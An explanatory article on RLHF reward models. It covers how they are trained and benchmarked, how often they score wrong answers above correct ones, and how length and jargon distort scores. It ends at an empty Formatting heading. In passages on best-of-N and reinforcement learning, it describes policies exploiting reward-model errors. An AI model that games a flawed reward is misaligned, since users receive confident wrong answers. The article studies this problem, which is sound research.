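# Reward models that score correct answers below wrong ones in reinforcement learning from human feedback

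## What is a reward model trained to predict?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for fine-tuning language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers use it for qualities that people can recognise but cannot easily define with rules, such as helpfulness or a suitable tone. People compare answers to the same prompt, and a separate model, called the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score any answer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

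The reward model stands in for human judgement during reinforcement learning. If it scores a wrong answer above a correct one, training pushes the language model towards the wrong answer. This can happen because the reward model learns to predict which of two answers a person would choose.

### The pipeline

The standard method comes from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues turned the language model GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors who wrote and ranked answers.

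Training started with GPT-3, which could only continue text and so made a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, gives the example of a model that responds to "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals. To correct this, contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 was trained to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The data set held about 13,000 prompts.

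Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 preference pairs, each with one answer marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

To build the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues took a fine-tuned language model, removed the final layer, which predicts the next word, and trained the rest to output a single number for a prompt and an answer. They used a reward model of 6 billion parameters throughout, because training one with 175 billion could be unstable. The largest InstructGPT model therefore learned from the scores of a model about one thirtieth its size.

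Last, they optimised the policy, the language model being trained. The policy answered about 31,000 new prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. This stage used no human labels. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a KL penalty from the reward, based on how far the policy's word probabilities move from those of the reference policy it started from. A weight called beta scales the penalty.

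Three procedures for this last step are common in the literature. One is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the policy's weights to make answers with better-than-expected scores more likely, while limiting the size of each update.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, does not train a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on preference pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with the reference policy as the baseline. DPO uses the same kind of labels as reward model training, so errors in the labels still affect it.

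Best-of-N leaves the policy's weights alone. It draws N answers to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest reward.

### From choices to scores

Preference data contain choices and no scores, so the reward model needs some rule that links the two. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B is then

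P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two equal scores give 0.5, and a larger gap gives a probability closer to one. Training looks for the scores under which the labellers' actual choices were most probable. In practice this means minimising the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

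loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

Suppose a half-trained reward model scores two answers to the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" It gives 0.4 to answer A, "Canberra," and 1.2 to answer B, "Great question! The capital of Australia is Sydney, its largest city and the home of the famous Opera House."

If the labeller chose A, the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's is −0.8. The predicted probability of the labeller's choice is then 0.31, and the loss is 1.17. Training raises A's score and lowers B's. If the difference reaches +1.5, the probability rises to 0.82 and the loss falls to 0.20.

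Now suppose the labeller was in a hurry, liked the fuller answer and chose B. The scores are the same as before, but the gap between the chosen and rejected answers is now +0.8, so the probability is 0.69 and the loss is only 0.37. Training widens the gap further in favour of Sydney.

The loss is calculated correctly in the second case too. It depends only on the prompt, the two answers and the label, and includes no term for whether "Sydney" is the right answer. Correctness affects the loss only through its influence on the labeller's choice.

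In the original recipe, Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to consider whether an answer was truthful, but gave priority to helpfulness in the training data when the criteria conflicted. In the final evaluations, they instead asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The reward model was therefore trained under different priorities from those used to judge the finished policy.

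The accuracy figures reported for reward models measure agreement with people, so they do not show how often the higher-scoring answer was true. Ouyang and colleagues report that their labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In a separate test, their reward models predicted the choices of labellers from the training group with 72.4% accuracy, and those of labellers outside it with 69.6%. These are respectable results, because reward models are trained to predict labellers' choices and these did so about as well as a second labeller would.

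A Bradley–Terry reward model can be trained on correctness. Someone with an answer key can build pairs in which the chosen answer is always correct and the rejected one always wrong, and Lambert points out that a model trained on such pairs is still a Bradley–Terry model. He also describes outcome reward models, which train on single answers marked correct or incorrect and output a probability of correctness. In ordinary RLHF, however, most preference labels record which answer somebody liked better. People like answers for many reasons besides truth, including length and tone, which can change while the facts stay the same.

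### What a score means

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a reward model's score is a learned preference signal that must be calibrated before it can be read as a probability. The paper warns against treating a high score as high confidence that an answer is right.

A single score has no fixed zero. Adding 100 to the scores of both answers about Australia leaves the gap, the probability and the loss unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, proves that adding any constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves the preference probabilities unchanged, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. So if an answer about Australia scores 3 and an answer about tax law scores 1, we can't conclude that the first answer is better. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' own answers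 averaged zero, but this sets one constant for the whole model and doesn't make scores comparable across prompts.

This limit comes from how people collect the data, since the usual data sets only compare answers to the same prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical reason for this restriction and argues that comparing answers across prompts can improve label quality.

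Scores from two different reward models are even harder to compare. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, a gap of 0.8 means odds of about 2.2 to 1. But reward models are trained with different objectives, and their scales differ enormously. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) measured how much the score of a sentence about an occupation changed when they replaced a male pronoun with a female one. The average change was 26.975 for Eurus-RM-7B and 0.002 for ArmoRM-8B. The researchers attribute the difference to scale, so it doesn't show that Eurus-RM-7B is ten thousand times more biased. They compare models using measures that depend only on the sign of a gap.

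### When the reward model fails

We can now define the failure. Take one prompt, one correct answer and one wrong answer. The reward margin is

margin = r(x, correct) − r(x, wrong),

and the reward model fails on this pair when the margin is negative. The half-trained model above, with its −0.8 on the capital of Australia, fails. Because both answers belong to the same prompt, any constant attached to the prompt cancels. Because the definition uses only the sign, a change of scale makes no difference, and one can count failures across reward models that share no scale.

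The training loss depends on the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. The margin is the correct answer's score minus the wrong answer's, so it equals that gap only where the labeller chose the correct answer. A reward model can therefore fit its training data almost perfectly and still have many negative margins.

When a reward model gives two answers nearly equal scores, their order is unstable. Ghazaryan and Dönmez scored identical inputs again, changing only the batch size (the number of texts processed together), and between 0.2% and 4.3% of the rankings flipped on a test of social stereotypes. A failure rate over many pairs is therefore stronger evidence than a single pair in which the wrong answer scores slightly higher.

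A reward model may score a right answer above a wrong one by too small a margin to be of much use. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a test suite for reward models, includes questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Part of the score depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the gap between the best-scoring and worst-scoring right ones. A reward model that scores "red" far above "green", and "green" only just above a wrong answer, mostly teaches the policy to say "red".

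A negative margin is also a different fault from the policy failing to produce the correct answer. Suppose best-of-N sampling draws four answers to the question about Australia. If all four are "Sydney", the policy has failed, and no reward model could have fixed that by choosing among them. If one is "Canberra" and the reward model ranks it below the others, the policy produced the correct answer but the selection step discarded it. The user reads "Sydney" in both cases, so distinguishing them requires giving the reward model both answers and comparing the scores. The reward model is itself a language model, so the margin may be negative because it lacks the fact too.

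### Judge models

So far "reward model" has meant a scalar model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Developers also use judge models, which are language models that receive written instructions, the prompt and one or more answers, and write a verdict or a grade. Lambert reproduces a widely used set of instructions for comparing two chatbots. It lists accuracy as one of six factors to consider, along with helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge is also instructed to ignore length. Such a judge doesn't need its own preference pairs, and it has no answer key unless someone puts one in the instructions.

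Lambert writes that judges tend to score below existing reward models on tests built for reward models. Malik and colleagues report more mixed results on spotting the correct answer. On mathematics, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, scored 89.8%, while Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the scalar model with the best overall average, scored 77.6%. On factual accuracy, the scalar model did better, scoring 84.6% to the judge's 75.5%. Both systems date from 2025, and newer judges may well do better.

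### Where learned rewards remain in use

Some reinforcement learning on language models does not use learned scores. For mathematics and programming, developers can often compute a verifiable reward by comparing the final answer with a known solution or by running tests on the code. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers used only prompts whose answers a program could check, so that they would not have to train a reward model or deal with its noise.

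Few requests to a chatbot can be checked this way. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book on this kind of training, recommends verifiable rewards wherever they are available, but it leaves open-ended helpfulness to learned rewards because most of it cannot be checked. Current systems often combine the two. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), which describes an open language model, uses a separate verifier for each checkable prompt. For the rest, it uses a generative reward model that compares each answer with a fixed reference answer. That model was trained on preference pairs with a loss much like the one above. Other systems have a judge model grade each answer on a written list of criteria, or rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this extends the training to tasks without a single right answer, but makes the reward depend heavily on the quality of the judge.

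## How often do reward models prefer a wrong answer to a correct one?

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used the open reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B to score three answers about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat shares a sealed box with a radioactive atom. The correct answer, which explained that the cat illustrates quantum superposition because it is both alive and dead until someone looks, scored 4.48. The same answer with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" scored 4.47. A longer answer that kept the wrong word and added a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics scored 4.66.

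The correct answer scores 0.01 above the short wrong answer and 0.18 below the long wrong one. If we read the scores as Bradley–Terry scores, a labeller would choose the correct answer over the short wrong one with probability 0.50, and over the long wrong one with probability 0.46. Both probabilities are close to 0.5, but best-of-N selection keeps the highest-scoring answer however small the margin, so it would always choose the long wrong answer from these three.

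One could defend the sentence that RM-Bench marks as wrong, because the cat's fate depends on the atom's and physicists call that kind of link entanglement. The effect of the extra clause is harder to justify. It raised the score by 0.19 without correcting the claim, while swapping the central concept had lowered the score by only 0.01.

To find out how common the failure is, we need many pairs that differ in correctness and in little else.

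### How RM-Bench works

Earlier benchmarks often lacked such pairs. To save money, their builders had a strong language model write the good answer and a weak one write the bad answer, so a reward model could do well by recognising the strong model's style.

In RM-Bench, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote nearly all the answers, right and wrong. For the chat questions, Liu, Yao and colleagues took 519 prompts that call for factual knowledge and had GPT-4o answer each one. They then used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's training, to make it insert factual errors into its own answer. Human annotators checked that the original answer was correct and that the altered one contained an error. Prompts that failed either check were discarded, which removed about two thirds of them. The final number of chat items is 183 in the paper's text and 129 in its summary table, which is small either way.

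The wrong answers in mathematics and programming were GPT-4o's own mistakes rather than planted errors. GPT-4o attempted each problem several times, and the researchers used answer keys and software tests to pick one correct and one incorrect attempt. They dropped problems that GPT-4o always or never solved, which left 529 mathematics items and 228 programming items.

Another 441 items concern safety. The "correct" answer refuses a harmful request or helps with a harmless one, so these items test behavior more than knowledge. For the harmful requests, a different model with its safety training removed wrote the bad answers.

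GPT-4o then rewrote every answer so that each had three versions: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing each version of the correct answer with each version of the wrong answer gives nine pairs per prompt.

| | Wrong: concise | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed, formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct: concise** | normal | hard | hard |
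| **Correct: detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Correct: detailed, formatted** | easy | easy | normal |

Both answers have the same style in the normal split. The correct answer is more elaborate in the easy split, and the wrong answer is more elaborate in the hard split.

A reward model that couldn't tell correct answers from wrong ones and had no bias towards any style would score about 50% on all three splits. One that judged only by elaborateness would score close to 100% on the easy split and close to 0% on the hard one. So a score well below 50% on the hard split indicates a consistent bias towards the more elaborate answer, strong enough to outweigh any ability to identify the correct one.

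The style control is imperfect. In the chat items, detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens (words or pieces of words) and detailed correct ones 351, so even in the normal split the wrong answer tends to be about 16% longer. GPT-4o could also remove the error that made an answer wrong when it shortens the answer from 400 tokens to 40. Length seems better controlled in the mathematics items, where right and wrong answers have nearly identical average lengths in every style.

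### The results of 2024

Liu, Yao and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best overall average. Its accuracy was 89.0% on the easy split, 74.7% on the normal split and 46.6% on the hard split, so it scored the wrong answer higher in about 11%, 25% and 53% of pairs, respectively.

On the hard split, where the wrong solution was the more elaborate one, this reward model scored only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in programming, which means it chose the wrong solution about seven times in ten. The overall scores are plain averages of the four domains, so the model's hard scores in chat and safety must have averaged around 64% to bring its total up to 46.6%. The safety items matter to anyone interested in factual or mathematical correctness, because nearly every leading model did well on them and they raise all the averages.

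The model that scored 46.6% on the hard split had the best overall average, but other models did better on that split. Nvidia's much larger Nemotron-340B-Reward reached 56.1%. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model trained with DPO, reached 69.4%, but only 57.5% on the easy split, so it seems to have preferred plainer answers. Of the twenty models with the best averages, seven scored above 50% on the hard split and thirteen below.

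I think the normal split gives a fairer estimate of how well reward models told correct answers from wrong ones in 2024, because it is designed so that style favours neither answer. The top twenty models scored between 64.8% and 74.7% on it, so they preferred the wrong answer in roughly a quarter to a third of pairs.

Scoring correctness separately did not solve the problem. Nemotron-340B-Reward gives each answer separate scores for several qualities, including correctness. Liu, Yao and colleagues plotted the correctness scores of right and wrong answers. The two groups separated clearly on safety items but largely overlapped in mathematics and programming.

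### The rise in 2025

These results are now out of date. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second generation of Skywork's reward models, which scored much higher.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (2024) | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
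| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M (experimental) | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The best regular release scores the wrong answer above the correct one in 5% of style-matched pairs, compared with 25% for its predecessor. On the hard split, the failure rate fell from 53% to 13.5%, and the experimental release lowers it to 6.5%.

The main change in the new model was its training data, 26 million preference pairs that people and language models had filtered and partly relabelled. The experimental release added pairs that the filter had thrown out, with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. Size and training objective don't explain the difference, because the new model has 8 billion parameters, like the old one, and uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

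RM-Bench scores vary between evaluations. Liu, Yao and colleagues report a score of 50.7% on the hard split for InternLM2-20B-Reward, another open model, while Liu, Zeng and colleagues report 62.8% for the same model. This 12.1-point gap is a reason to ignore small differences between papers, but it is far too small to explain a rise of 40 points.

### Did the test leak into the training data?

Scores on RM-Bench may have risen this fast because the reward model had already seen the answers. The 26 million pairs come from more than 40 public data sets, and RM-Bench takes its prompts from well-known public tests, so the two could easily overlap.

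Liu, Zeng and colleagues checked whether benchmark data had leaked into the training data. They removed every training example that shared a run of 13 tokens with a benchmark prompt. Later they searched for shorter overlaps, down to five tokens, in the answers as well as the prompts. Many overlaps that short are just common phrases, so they had a large language model check the matches for real leaks, and it confirmed none.

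I find this reassuring about copied text, but less so about paraphrases, which a search for identical word runs can miss. The developers of the reward model also ran all the checks themselves. Liu, Zeng and colleagues tracked benchmark scores during the project. They state that their procedure did not depend on their internal validation scores, and they picked model versions using their own human-checked data. Still, people who watch a benchmark for months can make choices that suit it, even if none of its data leaked into training.

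The Qwen3-8B reward model has about as many parameters as the Llama version and was trained on the same 26 million pairs, yet it scored only 70.1% on the hard split. If leaked test items in those pairs fully explained the Llama model's higher score, the Qwen model should have benefited too, unless Llama memorised the pairs much better or had already seen the material in its original training.

Llama-3.1-8B may be a better starting point than Qwen3-8B, but the evidence is mixed. It beat Qwen3-8B on all seven benchmarks that Liu, Zeng and colleagues used, although on most of them the lead was smaller than on RM-Bench. Malik and colleagues found no general advantage for Llama when they trained reward models on identical data, starting from Llama 3.1 8B and from Qwen 2.5 7B, an older relative of Qwen3. The two scored almost the same on RewardBench 2, at 72.8% and 73.3%, and the Qwen version was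 ten points better at mathematics.

Larger reward models also score higher, but the gain varies by base model. Among the Llama versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, the hard score rises from 57.8% at 1 billion parameters to 67.8% at 3 billion and 86.5% at 8 billion. Among the Qwen versions, going from 4 to 8 billion adds only two points. Nobody has yet explained this difference convincingly, so for now 86.5% is best read as the score of one particular combination of data and base model. Training a different base model on the same data could produce more than twice as many failures.

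### New questions from real users

Using new test questions is a better check for leakage than searching for matching text. Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 mostly from unpublished prompts that people had typed into chatbots. In its factuality test, the reward model scores four answers to a prompt, one accurate and three inaccurate, and passes only if it ranks the accurate one first. Random guessing would pass 25% of the time.

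Nine language models wrote the answers. Some responded to the prompt as usual, so any errors arose naturally, while others were instructed to include subtle mistakes. GPT-4o labeled each answer accurate or inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four, and the researchers discarded any set on which the two models disagreed. This removed about 30% of the sets and left 475.

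One set concerns the differences between Test cricket and one-day cricket. One wrong answer mentions a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes, which doesn't exist. Another says that both teams play at least four innings each, when each team bats at most twice. The second mistake looks much more like one a chatbot would make unprompted.

Malik and colleagues tried versions of the test with different kinds of wrong answer and found that natural errors were the hardest to catch. Reward models seem to be good at detecting errors that someone has planted. All the factual errors in RM-Bench's chat items are planted, so scores on those items probably overstate how well reward models catch a chatbot's ordinary mistakes.

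Skywork's 2024 reward model scored 69.9% on the factuality test, and its 2025 successor scored 84.6%, so the failure rate fell by about half, from 30% to 15%. The improvement carries over to this test's prompts, which come from a separate source, but it is smaller than on RM-Bench's normal split, where the failure rate fell to a fifth of its old value.

An 84.6% here is not directly comparable to a percentage on RM-Bench, because the correct answer has to score higher than three other answers instead of one. If the three comparisons were independent, an 84.6% pass rate would imply that the correct answer wins 94.6% of single comparisons, since 0.946 cubed is about 0.846. They are not independent, because all three involve the same correct answer, which may lose all of them if it gets a low score. The true rate for single comparisons must be at least 84.6%, and is probably somewhat below 94.6%.

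Part of the remaining failure seems to come from missing factual knowledge. When Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the same mixture of data, the one built on Llama's 8-billion-parameter model scored 74.3% on factuality, and the one built on the 70-billion-parameter model, which stores more facts, scored 81.3%. Training data had a similar or larger effect. Reward models with 8 billion parameters scored about 12 points higher on factuality when trained on a data set called Tulu than on an earlier Skywork data set, which was better for other skills.

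The filter kept only sets where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had picked the labelled answer as the most accurate, but the model scored just 73.3% when Malik and colleagues tested it as a judge on the finished benchmark. The wording of the prompts may explain the gap. While building the test, the researchers asked which answer was most accurate. In the evaluation, they asked for the best answer or for a grade out of ten, and reported whichever method worked better. Some of the gap could also be chance variation between runs. Even so, a model that can identify the accurate answer when asked about accuracy may well pick another one when asked about quality. The same weakness could affect any judge model that supplies rewards.

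### Exam questions

JudgeBench and PPE Correctness take a different route to reliable labels: they borrow questions that already have known answers.

The knowledge part of JudgeBench draws on MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult multiple-choice exam questions. The reward model or judge is given one correct and one incorrect response, so random guessing would score 50%. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored 50.6% as a judge and that OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 67.5% at its highest effort setting. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.6% and its experimental version 79.9%, so both still preferred the wrong response in 20–25% of pairs.

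Those are good results for small models. The smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 62.3%, well ahead of GPT-4o and level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model that small is unlikely to have more knowledge of academic subjects than GPT-4o. It may have learned to detect signs of a wrong answer, such as muddled working, without having the knowledge to identify the right one. Or GPT-4o may use its knowledge poorly when prompted as a judge. The scores don't show which explanation is correct. If the reward model does rely on such signs, it will have trouble with wrong answers that read smoothly.

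PPE Correctness combines five existing tests, which cover mathematics, programming, MMLU-Pro exam questions, graduate-level science and following exact instructions. Each prompt comes with 32 responses from a language model, so researchers can test both single pairs and best-of-N selection. Chance is again 50%. None of the earlier scalar reward models in Liu, Zeng and colleagues' comparison scored above 64.4%, though some of them scored more than 90% on the original RewardBench. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.4% and the experimental version 87.2%.

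In best-of-N selection, nearly all the new reward models chose better answers as N grew. The exception was the 1.7-billion-parameter version on graduate-level science, where drawing more candidates did not reliably help.

### Have all reward models improved since?

Skywork-Reward-V2's scores are still not typical of reward models. In *Diffusion Reward Models* (late September 2026), Wang, He and colleagues tested a new design on RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, JudgeBench, PPE and one other benchmark. Their model produces a range of possible scores for each answer, to reflect disagreement among people, and averages them. They describe it as competitive with strong scalar models and as approaching the performance of judges such as GPT-4o at far lower cost.

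GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had already beaten it by roughly 10 to 20 points on each of these benchmarks. Wang and colleagues used far less training data and were testing whether the new design helped when data and base model stayed the same, so this comparison doesn't count against the design. But it does mean a developer who picks a recent reward model cannot assume that the problem seen in 2024 has gone away.

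### Facts that the labelling models get wrong

All these failure rates depend on the labels being correct. It is mostly reasonable to trust the labels in mathematics, because there is an answer key. Factual questions from ordinary users have no answer key, and RewardBench 2 relies on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for labels, with spot checks by the researchers.

If both models that label the answers have learned the same popular myth, they will mark an answer that repeats it as accurate and one that corrects it as inaccurate. A reward model is then credited for preferring the myth and penalized for preferring the correction. This quite likely happens somewhere in the data, because language models learn from much the same text and tend to make the same mistakes.

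Liu, Zeng and colleagues provide some evidence on how reliable such labels are. They took preference pairs that people had checked with search engines and other tools, and relabelled them by other methods. On pairs with an objective answer, language models working alone agreed with the checked label 75% of the time, and people without language-model tools agreed 81% of the time. This suggests that unaided labels, whether from people or models, are a weak guide to the facts, though the figures do not give the error rate of RewardBench 2, where two models had to agree before a label counted.

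Discarding the questions on which GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed removes many bad labels, but those questions are also likely to be the difficult ones. The remaining questions test only for errors that both models could detect. A reward model's failure rate on harder or more obscure facts could be well above 15%.

### Answers that a policy has optimised

RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 also use fixed sets of answers, and nobody wrote those answers to get a high score from the reward model under test. In practice, best-of-N and reinforcement learning both favor answers that the reward model scores highly.

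A low failure rate on pairs can then turn into a high one. Take a reward model that puts a given wrong answer above the correct one 5% of the time, which is the rate of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B on RM-Bench's normal split. Now let the policy draw 16 answers to a hard question, of which one is correct and 15 are wrong. If the 15 comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one wrong answer would beat the correct one is

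1 − 0.95^15 ≈ 0.54.

The comparisons all use the same correct answer, so the real figure will usually be lower than 54%. It will still be far above 5%, because best-of-N fails if even one wrong answer scores higher than the correct one.

During reinforcement learning, an error that was rare at the start of training can become common if the reward model scores it highly. This may partly explain why Malik and colleagues found that benchmark scores predicted the results of best-of-N selection well but those of PPO much less reliably.

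## When do length, formatting and familiar style outweigh correctness?

A reward model scores a wrong answer above a correct one when some other difference between the two affects the score more than the error does. Benchmarks such as RM-Bench measure how often this happens. Researchers find out which differences cause it by changing one feature of an answer at a time and comparing the scores.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this for several features on the same five reward models. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family: the Llama version with 8 billion parameters, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, and the Qwen versions with 8 billion and 0.6 billion. The fourth is a Llama-based model that Malik and colleagues trained at the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth dates from 2023 and comes from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot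 project. It is built on DeBERTa, a language model that processes text but does not generate it. It scores 26.4% on RewardBench 2, about the same as guessing, while the other four score between 69.8% and 89.4%.

### Length

For the length experiment, Fein and colleagues used GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. A small chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers picked one correct and one wrong attempt for each. The correct attempts averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. The researchers then told the same model to rewrite each correct solution at two to three times the length, keeping the answer. The rewrites averaged 477 words.

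Each reward model compared the wrong solution first with the concise correct one and then with the verbose correct one.

| Reward model | Concise correct beats wrong | Verbose correct beats wrong | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
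| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

The older model rewards length. It picks the correct solution 83.7% of the time when that solution is the more verbose one, but does no better than chance when the two solutions are about equally long. It would presumably pick a verbose wrong solution about as often as a verbose correct one.

All four newer models do worse when the correct solution is verbose. For the Allen Institute model, the failure rate rises from 19% to 44%. The wrong solution is the same in both comparisons, so the longer rewrite alone changed the ranking from right to wrong on at least a quarter of the problems. Fein and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected when they curated the training data to remove the old preference for long answers. That is plausible, but the experiment compares finished models and does not isolate the cause.

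It may seem that a penalty on wordiness is an improvement, or at least a harmless fault. But it produces negative margins just as the old bias did, only on different pairs. Suppose that being correct adds 1 to an answer's score and that every 100 words add b. Then

margin = 1 + b × (words in correct answer − words in wrong answer) / 100.

With b = +0.5, a correct answer of 171 words scores below a wrong one of 477 words, with a margin of 1 − 1.53 = −0.53. With b = −0.5, the model ranks that pair correctly, but a correct answer of 477 words scores below a wrong one of 184 words, with a margin of about −0.47. Reversing the sign of b only changes which correct answers score below wrong ones. A test in which the wrong answer is always longer would miss the errors caused by a negative b.

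However, the newer models do not penalise length everywhere. Fein and colleagues found that all five reward models tended to give longer answers higher scores across the varied answers in RewardBench 2. The rank correlation between reward and length was 0.61 for the older model and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the newer ones. The Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 also does better on RM-Bench when the more elaborate answer is the correct one. But when Fein and colleagues had a small model produce 64 ordinary attempts at each maths problem, the newer models' rewards had almost no correlation with length within each problem (between −0.02 and 0.03).

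These models probably penalize padding. GPT-4o's detailed answers in RM-Bench may add useful explanation, while a solution to a school maths problem rarely needs 477 words. It is reasonable to score a concise correct solution above a padded correct one, but the penalty is sometimes too large and puts the padded solution below a wrong one.

Errors introduced in the rewrite could also explain part of the drop. Fein and colleagues describe checking the original solutions for correctness, but not the rewritten ones. If the chat model made an arithmetic error while padding a solution, the reward model was right to lower its score.

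Rewriting an answer to change its length also changes other features. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite answers to reverse their sentiment, then rewrite them again to restore it. If the rewrites had changed only sentiment, the rewards should have returned to their original values. Those from the reward model ArmoRM did not, because the rewriting model also changes things such as grammar and typing errors, which affect the score.

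Their remedy is to compare the first rewrite with the second instead of with the original. The rewriting model has then produced both texts, so the unintended changes it tends to make should cancel out. This works if those changes are the same in both directions and if their effect on the score simply adds to that of the feature under study. The first condition is doubtful for length, since expanding an answer gives more room for new errors than shortening it does. Fein and colleagues compared originals with single rewrites, so their figures may include some effect of the rewriting itself.

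### Do longer answers deserve a higher reward?

Some of the correlation between length and reward is legitimate, because longer answers often contain more information. A reply to "How do I prepare for a job interview?" that covers five useful points is better than one that covers two. A reward model that ignored this would predict people's preferences poorly.

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) study length bias through experiments on GPT-4 as a judge. They divide the quality of an answer into two parts. "Desirability" covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and does not depend on length. "Information mass" is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, which is roughly how hard the text is to predict from the question.

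When Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for concise, ordinary and detailed answers, the detailed ones won most often and the concise ones least often. They also repeated the same answer three times, which tripled its length without adding information. These tripled answers won less than half of their comparisons with ordinary answers. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost heavily. Length alone therefore did not determine this judge's choices, and Hu and colleagues argue that length helps mainly because longer answers give the reader more information.

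Penalising length can also make answers worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues point out that surface features carry some information about quality. They report that a length penalty during reinforcement learning shortened a model's answers but made it overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions.

The objection holds against anyone who treats every correlation between length and reward as an error, but it is a weaker defense of the reward models themselves. Hu and colleagues tested prompted judges, while the OpenAssistant reward model clearly does reward padding. More importantly, conditional entropy does not distinguish true information from false. An invented date is as hard to predict as a real one, so a wrong answer can gain "information mass" by adding false claims.

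Researchers can avoid the objection by holding correctness fixed and varying the length. Fein and colleagues explicitly allow rewards to depend on length, but say that verbosity alone should not lead a reward model to score an incorrect answer above a correct one. In their experiment, the longer solution gives the same final answer to the same problem and the wrong solution is no better than before, so extra information cannot justify scoring the wrong solution higher.

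When a question has no single correct answer, evaluators can control for length by comparing answers of similar length. Hu and colleagues built a version of AlpacaEval, a popular test for chatbots, that does this by matching each answer with a reference answer of similar length. Models trained with DPO still won more often than their counterparts without DPO training, but their advantage was smaller than on the standard test, so some of the apparent improvement had come from longer answers.

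In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared models' preferences with people's. They used the double-rewriting method to produce pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, use of lists or jargon. For each feature, three people voted on each of 100 pairs, and the researchers counted how often a model's preference conflicted with the majority. This separates preferences that people share from those that only the model has, but it doesn't test whether the answers people prefer are correct.

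The reward models' results varied widely by feature. On jargon, the models conflicted with the human majority in more than half of the pairs. In one example, a plain sentence about exercise, blood pressure and body weight is rewritten with terms like "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". The rate of conflict was similar for vague answers, which make many broad claims and few specific ones, and lower but still substantial for length. All four reward models had learned from the same Skywork data, so other training data might give a different pattern.

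### Formatting

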